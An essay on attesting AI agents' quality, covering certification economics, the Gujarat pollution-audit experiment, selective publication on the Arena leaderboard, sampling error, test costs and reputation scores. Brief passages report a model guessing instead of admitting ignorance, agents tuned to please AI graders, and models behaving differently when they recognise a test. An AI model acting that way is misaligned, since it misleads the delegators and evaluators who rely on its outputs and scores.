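Arena, a public ranking of AI models that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, now earns money from companies it ranks. It sells detailed performance analyses to model developers and other businesses, and its revenue had reached $100 million a year by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*). In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*). Arena said at the time that the world needed a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Selling to the companies it ranks is a conflict of interest, though not evidence of bias. Because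 members of the public cast the votes, Arena has less room for favouritism than an attester that assigns the scores itself.

### Why an honest monopoly may reveal little

An attester that never lies may still profit by revealing very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier maximizes its profit by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard.

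A simplified example shows why. Suppose agents' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each owner knows their own agent's quality, but delegators don't, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Owners have no other use for their agents. A single attester, which can measure quality perfectly, announces a flat fee and a rule for what it will publish.

If the attester publishes exact scores, owners of weak agents will not pay for the test. Suppose the fee is 0.25. An agent of quality 0.5 sells for 0.5 if tested, leaving its owner 0.25 after the fee. If untested, it sells for the average quality of all weaker agents, which is also 0.25. Only owners of better agents therefore pay for the test. The attester earns 0.25 from each agent in half the market, or an average of 0.125 across all agents, and no other fee would earn it more.

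Now suppose the attester publishes only the fact that an agent took the test. If delegators assume that any agent without a certificate is worthless, every owner needs one. Certified agents sell for the overall average, 0.5, so the attester can charge every owner almost 0.5. It earns four times as much for a certificate that gives delegators no information. If some agents were not worth hiring at all, the attester would have to exclude them to keep the certificate valuable, which explains the minimum standard.

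The attester could publish exact scores and still earn the same 0.5 per agent by charging each owner a fee equal to the agent's quality. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) proves a general version of this result. But a fee that rises with the score gives the attester a reason to inflate the score. Regulators blamed such fees for inflated credit ratings before the 2007–09 financial crisis, and reformers proposed flat fees paid in advance. Flat fees remove that incentive but make vague certificates more profitable.

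In Pollrich and Strausz's model this vagueness does no economic harm, because every good is worth selling and gets sold either way. But in delegation a router has to choose among agents, and if they all have the same certificate, it is back to choosing at random.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The attester has no competitors and always follows its announced rule, and delegators have no information of their own. Delegators also have to assume that an untested agent has the lowest possible quality. If they treated it as average, it would sell for 0.5 without a certificate, and no owner would pay for one that revealed nothing. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but in that model certifiers choose only how much to reveal. If they can also inflate results, competition for owners' business may favor the most generous certifier over the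 most informative one.

Vague certificates are common. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper, notes that the product tester Underwriters Laboratory awards pass or fail labels and typically keeps the exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use. Routers can discourage vagueness by giving little weight to any attestation that lacks a score and a sample size.

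### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested in the field whether changing auditors' incentives makes their reports more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit based on three visits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

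The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

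At the end of the second year the researchers compared auditors' readings with back-checks in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but the cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some auditors still understated pollution. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from bringing in more honest firms.

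Factories also polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extreme readings in the old system account for part of the average effect. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

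The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a factory from paying its auditor on the side. With back-checks alone, factories could still choose whom to hire, so auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence that accuracy pay works, but this was not a randomised comparison.

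### What carries over to agents

A marketplace that lists agents could run a similar system. It would collect a fixed fee from every owner, draw an attester at random from an approved panel, and have a second attester repeat a fifth of the tests.

Back-checks should be easier with agents than with factories. A factory's emissions change between visits, whereas a second attester can test the same version of an agent the next day. It can also calculate how far two honest results should differ. If B truly gets 85% of reports right, the gap between two tests of 400 reports has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of more than 5 points would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The second attester needs new questions of the same difficulty, because repeating the old ones would not reveal that B's owner had seen them in advance.

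The compulsion behind Gujarat's audits is harder to copy. The regulator could fine factories or cut off their electricity, yet about 30% of those in the study submitted no audit in a given year. Nobody forces an agent's owner to take a test, and an owner who dislikes the randomly chosen attester can go to a friendlier one outside the panel. This defeats the system if routers accept both attestations. To prevent it, either the marketplace would need enough business to require its own tests for listing, or routers would have to ignore attestations from attesters the owners picked.

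The attester's fee matters too. The researchers paid auditors almost twice the old market price, and the back-checks cost extra. If price competition in an agent marketplace pushed the fee below the cost of a real test, attesters would probably invent results, as auditors in Gujarat did before the study.

### Publishing only the best result

An owner can mislead delegators even when every attester is honest. Suppose an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks takes a 100-task test. Luck will move its score up or down by about 4 points. If the owner has the agent take ten such tests, each with new tasks, and publishes only the best score, that score will average about 86%.

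| Attempts | Average best score, 100 tasks | Average best score, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% |
| 5 | 85% | 82% |
| 10 | 86% | 83% |
| 27 | 88% | 84% |

Suppose an agent takes the test ten times and publishes only its best score. All ten signatures are valid and all ten scores are true. Even if the published attestation gives the correct sample size, date and marking rule, it can mislead because it omits the other nine results. A competitor that truly succeeds 85% of the time and takes the test once will lose to this agent more often than not.

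Longer tests reduce the gain from luck but don't remove it, since quadrupling the number of tasks only halves it. Publishing all ten results would give delegators evidence from 1,000 tasks, with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

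*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested many unreleased versions in private, then published a score for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the period before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

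They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer free to publish only the better score would have gained several places each time.

In its reply, Arena said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but selective publication can raise a developer's score through noise alone. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that the policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, did state in the rules it published that month that it would share an unreleased model's result privately with the developer.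 The quoted part of the policy does not address testing many versions at once, and Arena promised to state explicitly that this was allowed.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing 20, which is inconsistent. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated that the bias was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank as new votes arrived.

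The identical copies had margins of about 20 points either way, so by a rough calculation, luck alone would make the best of ten such copies score only about 15 points too high on average. A larger gain requires real differences in how much voters like the versions. Arena argued that finding the version people prefer is a benefit of testing.

That defence works if voters want the same thing as the delegator. Singh and colleagues found signs that they may not. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the result does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard, because a language model marks ArenaHard. The experiment still shows a risk for attesters, because every extra attempt can give an owner more material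 for training towards the test.

Binding also failed in Meta's case, because the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was not the version people could download. Meta had customised it to appeal to voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and that they were changing their rules.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out its rules as of April 2026, requires developers who want a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It had originally promised to do this only when more than ten versions were tested in parallel. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired,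 as Singh and colleagues had recommended, and it shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

Arena did not adopt the main recommendation, a ban on withholding results. Under the later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions, receive the scores privately and withdraw a version before its test is finished. New votes gradually correct the published model's score, but visitors never learn how the other versions did.

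### Collusion and shared mistakes

An owner can publish scores selectively even when attesters are honest, but can also recruit a dishonest attester. The attester might change some marks, leave out the hardest tasks, or give the owner the questions in advance. In that last case, the marking would still be correct. The owner might also secretly control the attester. Running the test in protected hardware prevents anyone from altering marks once it has started, but it cannot detect that someone leaked the questions beforehand.

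Secret tests make collusion harder to detect. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators that hide some or all of their testing process. Secrecy stops owners from training their agents on the questions, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions were fair or the marks correct. As a compromise, the attester could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that others can re-mark old tests.

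Using several attesters protects against individual mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose each of three attesters has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a weak agent. If their errors are independent, a majority will pass it only 2.8% of the time. But if all three mark answers with the same language model, and that model accepts revenue figures in the wrong currency, they will all make the same mistake. The chance of a wrong majority then stays at 10%, even though their agreement looks like confirmation.

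Averaging scores from several attesters reduces error less when the attesters share a source of error. If each attester's score has a typical error of 4 points and the errors are independent, averaging five scores cuts the typical error to about 1.8. If half of the variance comes from a shared source, such as the same set of questions, the typical error of the average is about 3.1 points, and adding more attesters can't bring it below 2.8. Delegators therefore need to know which test and which judge model each attester used, as well as who signed the score.

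### Testing the remedies

Registering every attempt is the most direct way to counter selective publication. The owner would have to enter each test in a public log before it began, and the attester would publish the result whatever it was, so a missing result would be visible. But if new identities are easy to create, an owner can register the same agent under ten names, test each once and advertise only the highest score. The log would show ten agents with one attempt each. To reveal the repeated attempts, it would have to count them by legal owner and type of task, which requires stronger identity checks than most agent protocols make.

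A simpler rule is to test the agent again after the owner has chosen which version to offer. In the earlier example, the agent whose best score was 86% would average 80% on the new test. The new result has to replace the old one, because averaging the two would still leave the score 3 points too high. The owner must also agree in advance that the new result will be published. Otherwise, they could treat the new test as an eleventh attempt and again report only the best score.

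Several attesters can make selective publication worse. If ten of them each test an agent once and the owner chooses which attestation to show, the result is the same 86%. Multiple attesters help with this only if delegators see all the results. They do make bribery more expensive, since the owner has to corrupt most of the panel. Assigning attesters at random makes bribery harder still, because the owner cannot arrange a deal with a particular attester in advance.

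Attesters could also put up a deposit and lose it if somebody proves a score wrong. Suppose an attester can gain $1,000 by inflating a score, and a second attester repeats 20% of tests. If the repeat always exposed the false score, any deposit above $5,000 would make cheating unprofitable. But small inflation is hard to prove. If the attester reports 90% for an agent whose true success rate is 85%, a repeat on 400 tasks has only about an even chance of showing a gap of more than 5 points, so the deposit would have to exceed $10,000. An honest attester's score would also be more than 5 points above the repeat about 2.5% of the time, so taking the deposit after a single such gap would punish some honest attesters.

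Judging an attester on many back-checks is fairer. Over 20 of them, an honest attester's average gap should be within about 1 point of zero, so even a habit of adding 2 points would usually be detectable. An attester that inflated only one score in twenty by 10 points would have a normal-looking average, but the gap on that score would be about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

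Legal liability faces similar problems of proof. Suppose a delegator hires an agent attested at 90% that is really right 80% of the time. The delegator will get about 20 wrong reports in every 100 instead of 10, but it cannot show which of the 20 it would have avoided with an honest score. The threat of punishment also means little without checks. Under Gujarat's old rules, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, yet 29% of readings were false. An attester with few assets can also close down and reopen under another name, so delegators can rely on its liability only if it has put up a deposit or carries insurance.

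## How accurate is an attestation, what does it cost, and when is it worth it?

Even an honest attester tests an agent on only a limited number of tasks, so the score it signs is an estimate. A longer or more realistic test gives a better estimate but costs more, and the owner may change the agent before the test has paid for itself.

### How many tasks a score needs

If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of all tasks of a certain kind, and the attester tests it on *m* of them drawn at random, the score's standard error (its typical distance from *p*) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). Extraction agent B got 340 of 400 reports right, so its score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/400), or about 1.8 percentage points. B's true success rate on such reports is probably between 81.5% and 88.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

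Comparing two agents takes more tasks because both scores contain errors. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the agents' true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, this requires about 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² tasks per agent.

| True success rates | Tasks needed per agent |
|---|---|
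| 0.90 and 0.70 | 60 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 200 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 680 |
| 0.90 and 0.88 | 3,800 |

A short test can expose a bad agent, but separating two good ones soon becomes expensive.

A router can work with fewer test tasks, since it only has to pick the better agent without proving that it is better. Suppose two agents with true success rates of 0.90 and 0.85 each take a 400-task test. The difference will be statistically significant only 57% of the time, but the better agent will score higher about 98% of the time. With 40 tasks each, the router would pick the worse agent about one time in four.

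Giving both agents the same tasks also helps, because a hard task then counts against both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluation, recommends such paired tests. If the two agents' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 350 shared tasks would be as good as 680 separate ones. But the attester would have to reuse its tasks, which gives owners more chances to learn them.

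Some of the error comes from the agent's own inconsistency. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. Each set-up's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice did not make the results repeatable.

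Repeating a test reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from drawing unusually easy or hard tasks. One of the models, Devstral 2, averaged 63.5%, and its score typically moved by 1.1 points from run to run. By the formula above, the full standard error of a single run is about 2.2 points. Ten runs of the same 500 tasks would reduce it only to about 1.9, whereas one run of 5,000 different tasks would reduce it to 0.7. An attester with enough tasks should therefore add new tasks before repeating any.

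Repeated runs are still useful for measuring an agent's consistency. Bjarnason and colleagues found that another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt and 53% at least once in five attempts. A delegator that can recognise a correct result and try again would get a higher success rate from this agent than its attested score.

Ranking agents by score introduces another error. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that the top-ranked agent tends to be lucky as well as good, so its score is too high on average. This happens even if every agent takes a fair test exactly once. If ten agents all had a true success rate of 0.85 and took 400-task tests, the highest score would average about 0.88. Pulling every score towards the pool's average, as the router did when it compared B with C, partly corrects for this.

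### Does the test predict the next task?

The standard error applies to the delegator's tasks only if they resemble the attester's. A longer test doesn't help if the tasks differ, or if the agent has seen the questions before. If an agent succeeds on 70% of new tasks, but has seen a fifth of the test questions and gets all of those right, its test score will average 76% however long the test is.

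Public tests of agents have had many such problems. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine tests, removed one agent set-up in December 2025 because it contained leaked test data. An earlier review found that 12 of 17 agent benchmarks lacked a suitable set of held-back tasks. In the original version of one customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

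Owners can also tune an agent to a test even when its questions are private. If a language model marks the answers, for instance, an owner can train the agent to write in the style that such models score highly.

Even without leaks or tuning, success on one task is often a poor guide to success on another. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, compared which agents solved which tasks in eight benchmarks. The average correlation between two tasks in the same benchmark ranged from 0.03 for web browsing to 0.30 for command-line work. Noise in single passes and failures lowers these figures, and an average over many tasks can still rank agents well. But the low correlations are a reason to be cautious about choosing an agent for one skill based on its score for another.

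A high overall score can hide a tendency to guess. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra also answered more factual questions correctly than any model except Fable 5.2, but that it guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it did not know.

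Both results can be true because the index combines nine tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the rate of guessing a weight of only 5%. If Astra had never guessed, its overall score would have risen by about 3 points out of 100. A 5% weight may be sensible for a general ranking, but a delegator requesting revenue figures would probably set it much higher.

Prakash's example request told the extraction agent to report a failure openly if the figures were missing. Suppose they are missing from 10 of 100 reports. An agent that guessed in 59% of those cases would invent figures for about six reports, and the delegator might not notice. The 59% comes from questions answered from memory, so the rate could be quite different for an agent reading a document. To measure that rate, the attester would have to test the agent on some reports without the figures.

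Users also thought less of Astra than its rank would suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that feedback was mostly negative. He thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often misses what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement.

A test can also understate ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents can do considerably better when evaluators let them use more computing power. A delegator who allows an agent more computing power than the attester did may therefore get better results than the score would predict, and one who allows less may get worse. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their scores may not reflect their ordinary work.

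### How quickly scores go out of date

In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored 4 points higher on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Sol followed in mid-November. If an owner always switched to the newest Sol model, a three-month attestation from late September would have gone out of date twice.

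Updates can also make an agent worse at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points in the overall index, but Artificial Analysis found that it scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on one coding test, because it left key facts out of its answers more often. A router that treated each new version as at least as good as the last would have missed the drop.

An old score still has some value after an update. Suppose updates typically move an agent's success rate by 5 points in either direction. B's old result, with its standard error of 1.8 points, would then estimate the new version's success rate with a typical error of about 5.3 points, the same as a fresh test of about 45 tasks. The attester could therefore run a short test after each update, combine it with the old result, and repeat the full test only if the two disagreed.

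Tests go out of date too. Artificial Analysis used version 4.3.2 of its index in late September, but by mid-November it was using version 5, which has a different set of tests. A router can't safely compare an agent's score on the old version with a rival's score on the new one.

If upgrading B's model would invalidate its attestation, B's owner has to weigh the improvement against the price of another test. Some owners will put off upgrades, and others will make them without telling the attester.

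### What agent evaluations cost

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and the attester pays for the model's work at each step. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) collected June 2026 prices for three leading models. One pass through 500 software repairs cost $715 to $935. GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, cost $122 with the cheapest model and $1,305 with the most expensive.

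In September, Artificial Analysis measured a cost per task of $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra across the tests in its index. At the low end, *PiSAs* (2026) cost about $0.24 per run, including marking, to test how agents that serve several users handle private information.

| Test | Cost per task | Cost of 680 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy scenarios (PiSAs) | $0.24 | $160 |
| Intelligence Index | $0.72–3.26 | $490–2,220 |
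| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | $1.43–1.87 | $970–1,270 |
| General assistance (GAIA) | $0.74–7.91 | $500–5,380 |

An agent's design can affect the cost of testing it more than the type of task does. On 50 software repairs, Ndzomga found costs from $0.08 to $32 per task. Higher spending did not always produce better results. According to Hugging Face, one web-browsing agent cost $1,577 to test and got 40% of its tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. If an attester charged every owner the same fee, owners of agents that are cheap to test would subsidize owners of expensive ones.

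Prices for a given level of ability are falling quickly. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 64% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 5 points higher. But the best models are often still expensive, and owners who want the highest score will tend to use them.

B's own test would use much less computing. Reading 400 reports at 5,000 tokens each takes 2 million tokens, which would cost between $4 and $20 at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. Preparing the answers would cost $2,000 if a person paid $30 an hour needed ten minutes to find and record the right figures in each report. The attester could spread this cost over many candidates, but only until the questions leaked. Using protected hardware would cost more. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version of their system with suitable graphics processors to cost about five times as much as ordinary testing, although Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown for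 the hardware itself.

Attesters can save money by leaving out tasks that do not help to rank agents, such as those that all or none of them can solve. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable, especially for agents built on unfamiliar software. A shortened test may therefore be good enough for choosing among agents, but not for deciding whether to delegate at all, which requires knowing how often an agent succeeds.

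The possible saving also depends on how closely matched the agents are. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished tests to see how early an evaluator could have stopped and still reached the same verdict on pairs of agents. With wrong verdicts allowed in at most 5% of cases and no verdict in at most 25%, AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

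Shi and colleagues instead stop individual tasks early, once a small program trained on earlier agents' behaviour can predict the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the number of steps by 26% and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. An attester that uses this method signs a score that is partly a prediction, and an owner who knew which behaviour the program associates with success might train an agent to imitate it.

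### The break-even point

Suppose a delegator choosing among ten agents pays $500 to test each one, roughly the price of 680 tasks at GPT-6.1 Sol's rate, and each successful task is worth $1. In Prakash's simulation, routing on true quality gained 0.27 over random choice. If that is a gain in success rate, the tests earn the delegator $0.27 per task, so it must delegate about 18,500 tasks before the attestations expire to recover the $5,000 cost. If the attestations last three months, that is about 200 tasks a day.

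Testing *k* agents at a price of *C* per test breaks even after *kC*/(*vg*) tasks, where *v* is the value of a successful task and *g* is the gain in success rate. This number changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Tasks needed before the scores expire |
|---|---|
| None | 18,500 |
| Each success is worth $10 | 1,850 |
| Each success is worth 5 cents | 370,000 |
| Each test costs $2,200 | 81,500 |
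| All ten agents need a second full test halfway through | 37,000 |
| The router would otherwise use the inflated scores in the simulation (0.55) | 12,500 |
| The router could already reach 0.85 without attestation | 50,000 |
| The router could already reach 0.90 without attestation | 100,000 |

The value of a success should include the harm it prevents. If a wrong revenue figure would cost the delegator $50, attestation pays for itself after a few hundred tasks. But if all ten agents were updated weekly and every update needed a full test, attestation would take 18,500 tasks a week to pay for itself.

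Comparing attestation with random choice overstates its benefit, since most delegators know something about their candidates. A delegator that has used one good agent for months gains only the difference between that agent and the best one. The gain of 0.27 in Prakash's simulation is also an upper limit for such a pool. If leaks and poorly matched tasks halved the gain, the delegator would need 37,000 tasks.

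Testing all ten agents is often a mistake. Suppose each agent's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 95%, each test costs $500, and the delegator has 18,500 tasks worth $1 each. An untested agent would succeed 70% of the time on average. The best of three tested agents would average 82.5%, which is worth about $2,300 more than an untested agent for $1,500 in tests, a net gain of about $800. The best of ten would average 90.5%, which is worth about $3,800 more than an untested agent for $5,000 in tests, a net loss of about $1,200.

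Testing in two rounds can find the best agent for less money. Hugging Face describes a method called Flash-HELM, which runs cheap tests on every candidate and expensive ones only on the leaders. At the same price per task, the delegator could test all ten agents on 50 tasks each for about $370, then fully test the best three for $1,500. If the best agent were among those three, the delegator would break even at about 6,900 tasks instead of 18,500.

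### Which owners seek attestation?

Competition may push owners to take a test that nobody requires. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the monopoly attester example, but testing is free and accurate. If no owner took the test, every agent would sell for the average, 0.5, so owners of agents above 0.5 would gain by taking it. The remaining agents would then average 0.25, so owners of those above 0.25 would gain by taking the test too. This continues until only the worst agent has no attestation. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leads delegators to treat a missing attestation as a bad sign.

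Unravelling stops early if the test costs money. Suppose it costs 0.1, and owners of agents below some quality *t* don't have them tested. Agents without attestations then sell for *t*/2. The owner of an agent of quality *t* gets *t* − 0.1 with the test and *t*/2 without it. These are equal when *t* is 0.2, so agents below 0.2 stay unattested and sell for 0.1. The cut-off is always twice the cost of the test, and at a cost of 0.5 or more no owner would pay for one.

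In this model, owners as a group lose money by testing. Attestations raise the price of good agents and lower the price of bad ones, but the average price stays at 0.5. Four fifths of owners pay 0.1 for a test, so testing costs owners an average of 0.08 per agent. Those who test still have to pay, because delegators would otherwise assume their agents were poor. Tests create value only when they change which agent does the work, such as when a router uses the results to pick a better one.

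How a router treats missing scores also affects which agents get tested. In the earlier routing example, the router assumed that the untested agent A was average. If every router did this, an agent without an attestation would be worth 0.5, and only owners of agents above 0.6 would pay for the test, so the share of agents with attestations would fall from 80% to 40%. A router that keeps records can instead use the average success rate of the unattested agents it has tried, which restores most of the pressure on owners to have their agents tested.

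In practice, owners often don't know how good their agents are. Since most models overestimate their own success, some owners will pay for a test their agent is unlikely to do well on. Others may rightly decide that even a good score wouldn't earn back the price of the test. If a router sends every task to the best of ten agents, the other nine owners pay for a test and get no work. If each owner has a one in ten chance of coming first, a $500 test is worthwhile only if winning would bring at least $5,000 in profit.

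### Small entrants and who should pay

The price of an attestation doesn't depend on how much work an agent gets. If an attestation costs $500 and the agent does 100,000 tasks before the attestation expires, the owner pays half a cent per task. If the agent does only 500 tasks, the owner pays $1 per task, which may be more than the agent earns per task.

In the unravelling model, this can keep good newcomers from proving their quality. Suppose a test costs a large owner 0.1 per unit of business, and delegators judge small owners as a separate group. For owners with a third as much business, the test costs 0.3 per unit, so only those whose agents' quality is above 0.6 take it. For owners with a fifth as much, the test costs 0.5 per unit and nobody takes it. Delegators then can't tell an excellent small entrant from a poor one, and both get the same low price. Frequent updates make the problem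 worse because the small owner has to pay each time.

High prices also limit the number of attesters. Hugging Face argues that academic groups, safety institutes and journalists are now limited more by money than by technical ability when they evaluate agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first round cost about $40,000, and running each task eight times to measure reliability would have cost about $320,000. With fewer independent attesters, owners and delegators have less choice about whom to trust.

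A delegator with enough work to pass the break-even point can pay for the tests itself. It can also have the attester test agents on the delegator's own past tasks, which should predict its future results better than a general test. Smaller delegators could share the cost through a marketplace that adds a small charge to every task. With ten agents and 200,000 tasks per quarter, $5,000 of testing would add 2.5 cents to each task. Newcomers would not need much money to enter, and an agent's owner would not be the attester's customer.

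Free tests would attract owners with agents that are unlikely to pass, or with many copies of the same agent. The marketplace could discourage this by charging owners for a short first round and paying for the full test only if the agent passes. A first round of 50 tasks would cost about $37. With a pass mark of 40, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks would pass about 99% of the time, and one that succeeds on 65% would pass about 2% of the time.

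## Can reputation do the same job?

A reputation score draws on jobs that customers have already paid for, so it keeps up with changes to an agent. If extraction agent B processes 100 reports a day and its owner switches to a new model, customers will have seen 700 results from the new version within a week, more than the 400 in B's original test. But the score is reliable only if customers judge those results correctly and report them honestly, and if B's owner can't escape a bad record by starting again under a new name.

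### From finished jobs to a score

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, describe a typical calculation. Customers rate each of an agent's jobs from −1 to 1, and the agent's score is the average rating, weighted toward recent jobs. Each score also has a reliability between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of ratings and falls as they vary more.

Suppose a delegator has rated 20 reports from agent C, giving 1 to each of the 18 correct ones and −1 to the other two. If all the ratings count equally, C's score is 0.8. The score's reliability is the product of two numbers. The first is the number of ratings divided by a chosen target. If the target is 40, this is 20/40 = 0.5. The second is one minus half the average distance between the ratings and the score. The average distance is 0.36, so this is 1 − 0.36/2 = 0.82. The reliability is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

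The delegator can also ask C's other customers. If they rated 40 reports and found 30 correct, their score for C is 0.5, with a reliability of 0.625. FIRE weights each source by its reliability and by an importance that the user sets. Huynh and colleagues gave a customer's own experience twice the importance of other customers' ratings. With those weights, C's combined score would be 0.67, which corresponds to about 84% correct reports.

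Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's public record from the delegator's private decision about how good a record has to be. A delegator might accept 84% for a rough summary but not for figures that go straight into a contract.

More ratings reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct customers' mistakes in judging the work. Suppose B gets 80% of reports right and customers notice only half of its errors. They will rate 90% of its reports as correct, however many they see. An agent whose errors are hard to spot will look better than an equally good agent whose errors are obvious. An attester that already knows the right answers avoids this problem.

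Customers also need a reason to submit ratings. In *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, Jurca and Faltings ask why agents should report reputation information at all. A delegator that has found an excellent extraction agent gains little by telling its competitors.

### Newcomers and cheap identities

A new agent with an attestation can show 400 results before its first job. A new agent without one has to win its first jobs with no record, and delegators have reason to be suspicious because it may be an old agent with a bad record and a new name.

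In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in a game where players meet in random pairs and can see the history attached to each other's names. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

When players can't change their names, they can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. A cheat gains 1 immediately, but in the next round gets −1 instead of 1. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the cheat has at least an even chance of still being in the game for that round.

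If players can change names freely, the cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid punishment. Players can prevent this by making every newcomer "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established players at first. The cheat then loses as much as it gains by changing names, but honest newcomers get the same poor treatment. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation. Easily replaced identities therefore lead to distrust of newcomers, even when most of them are honest.

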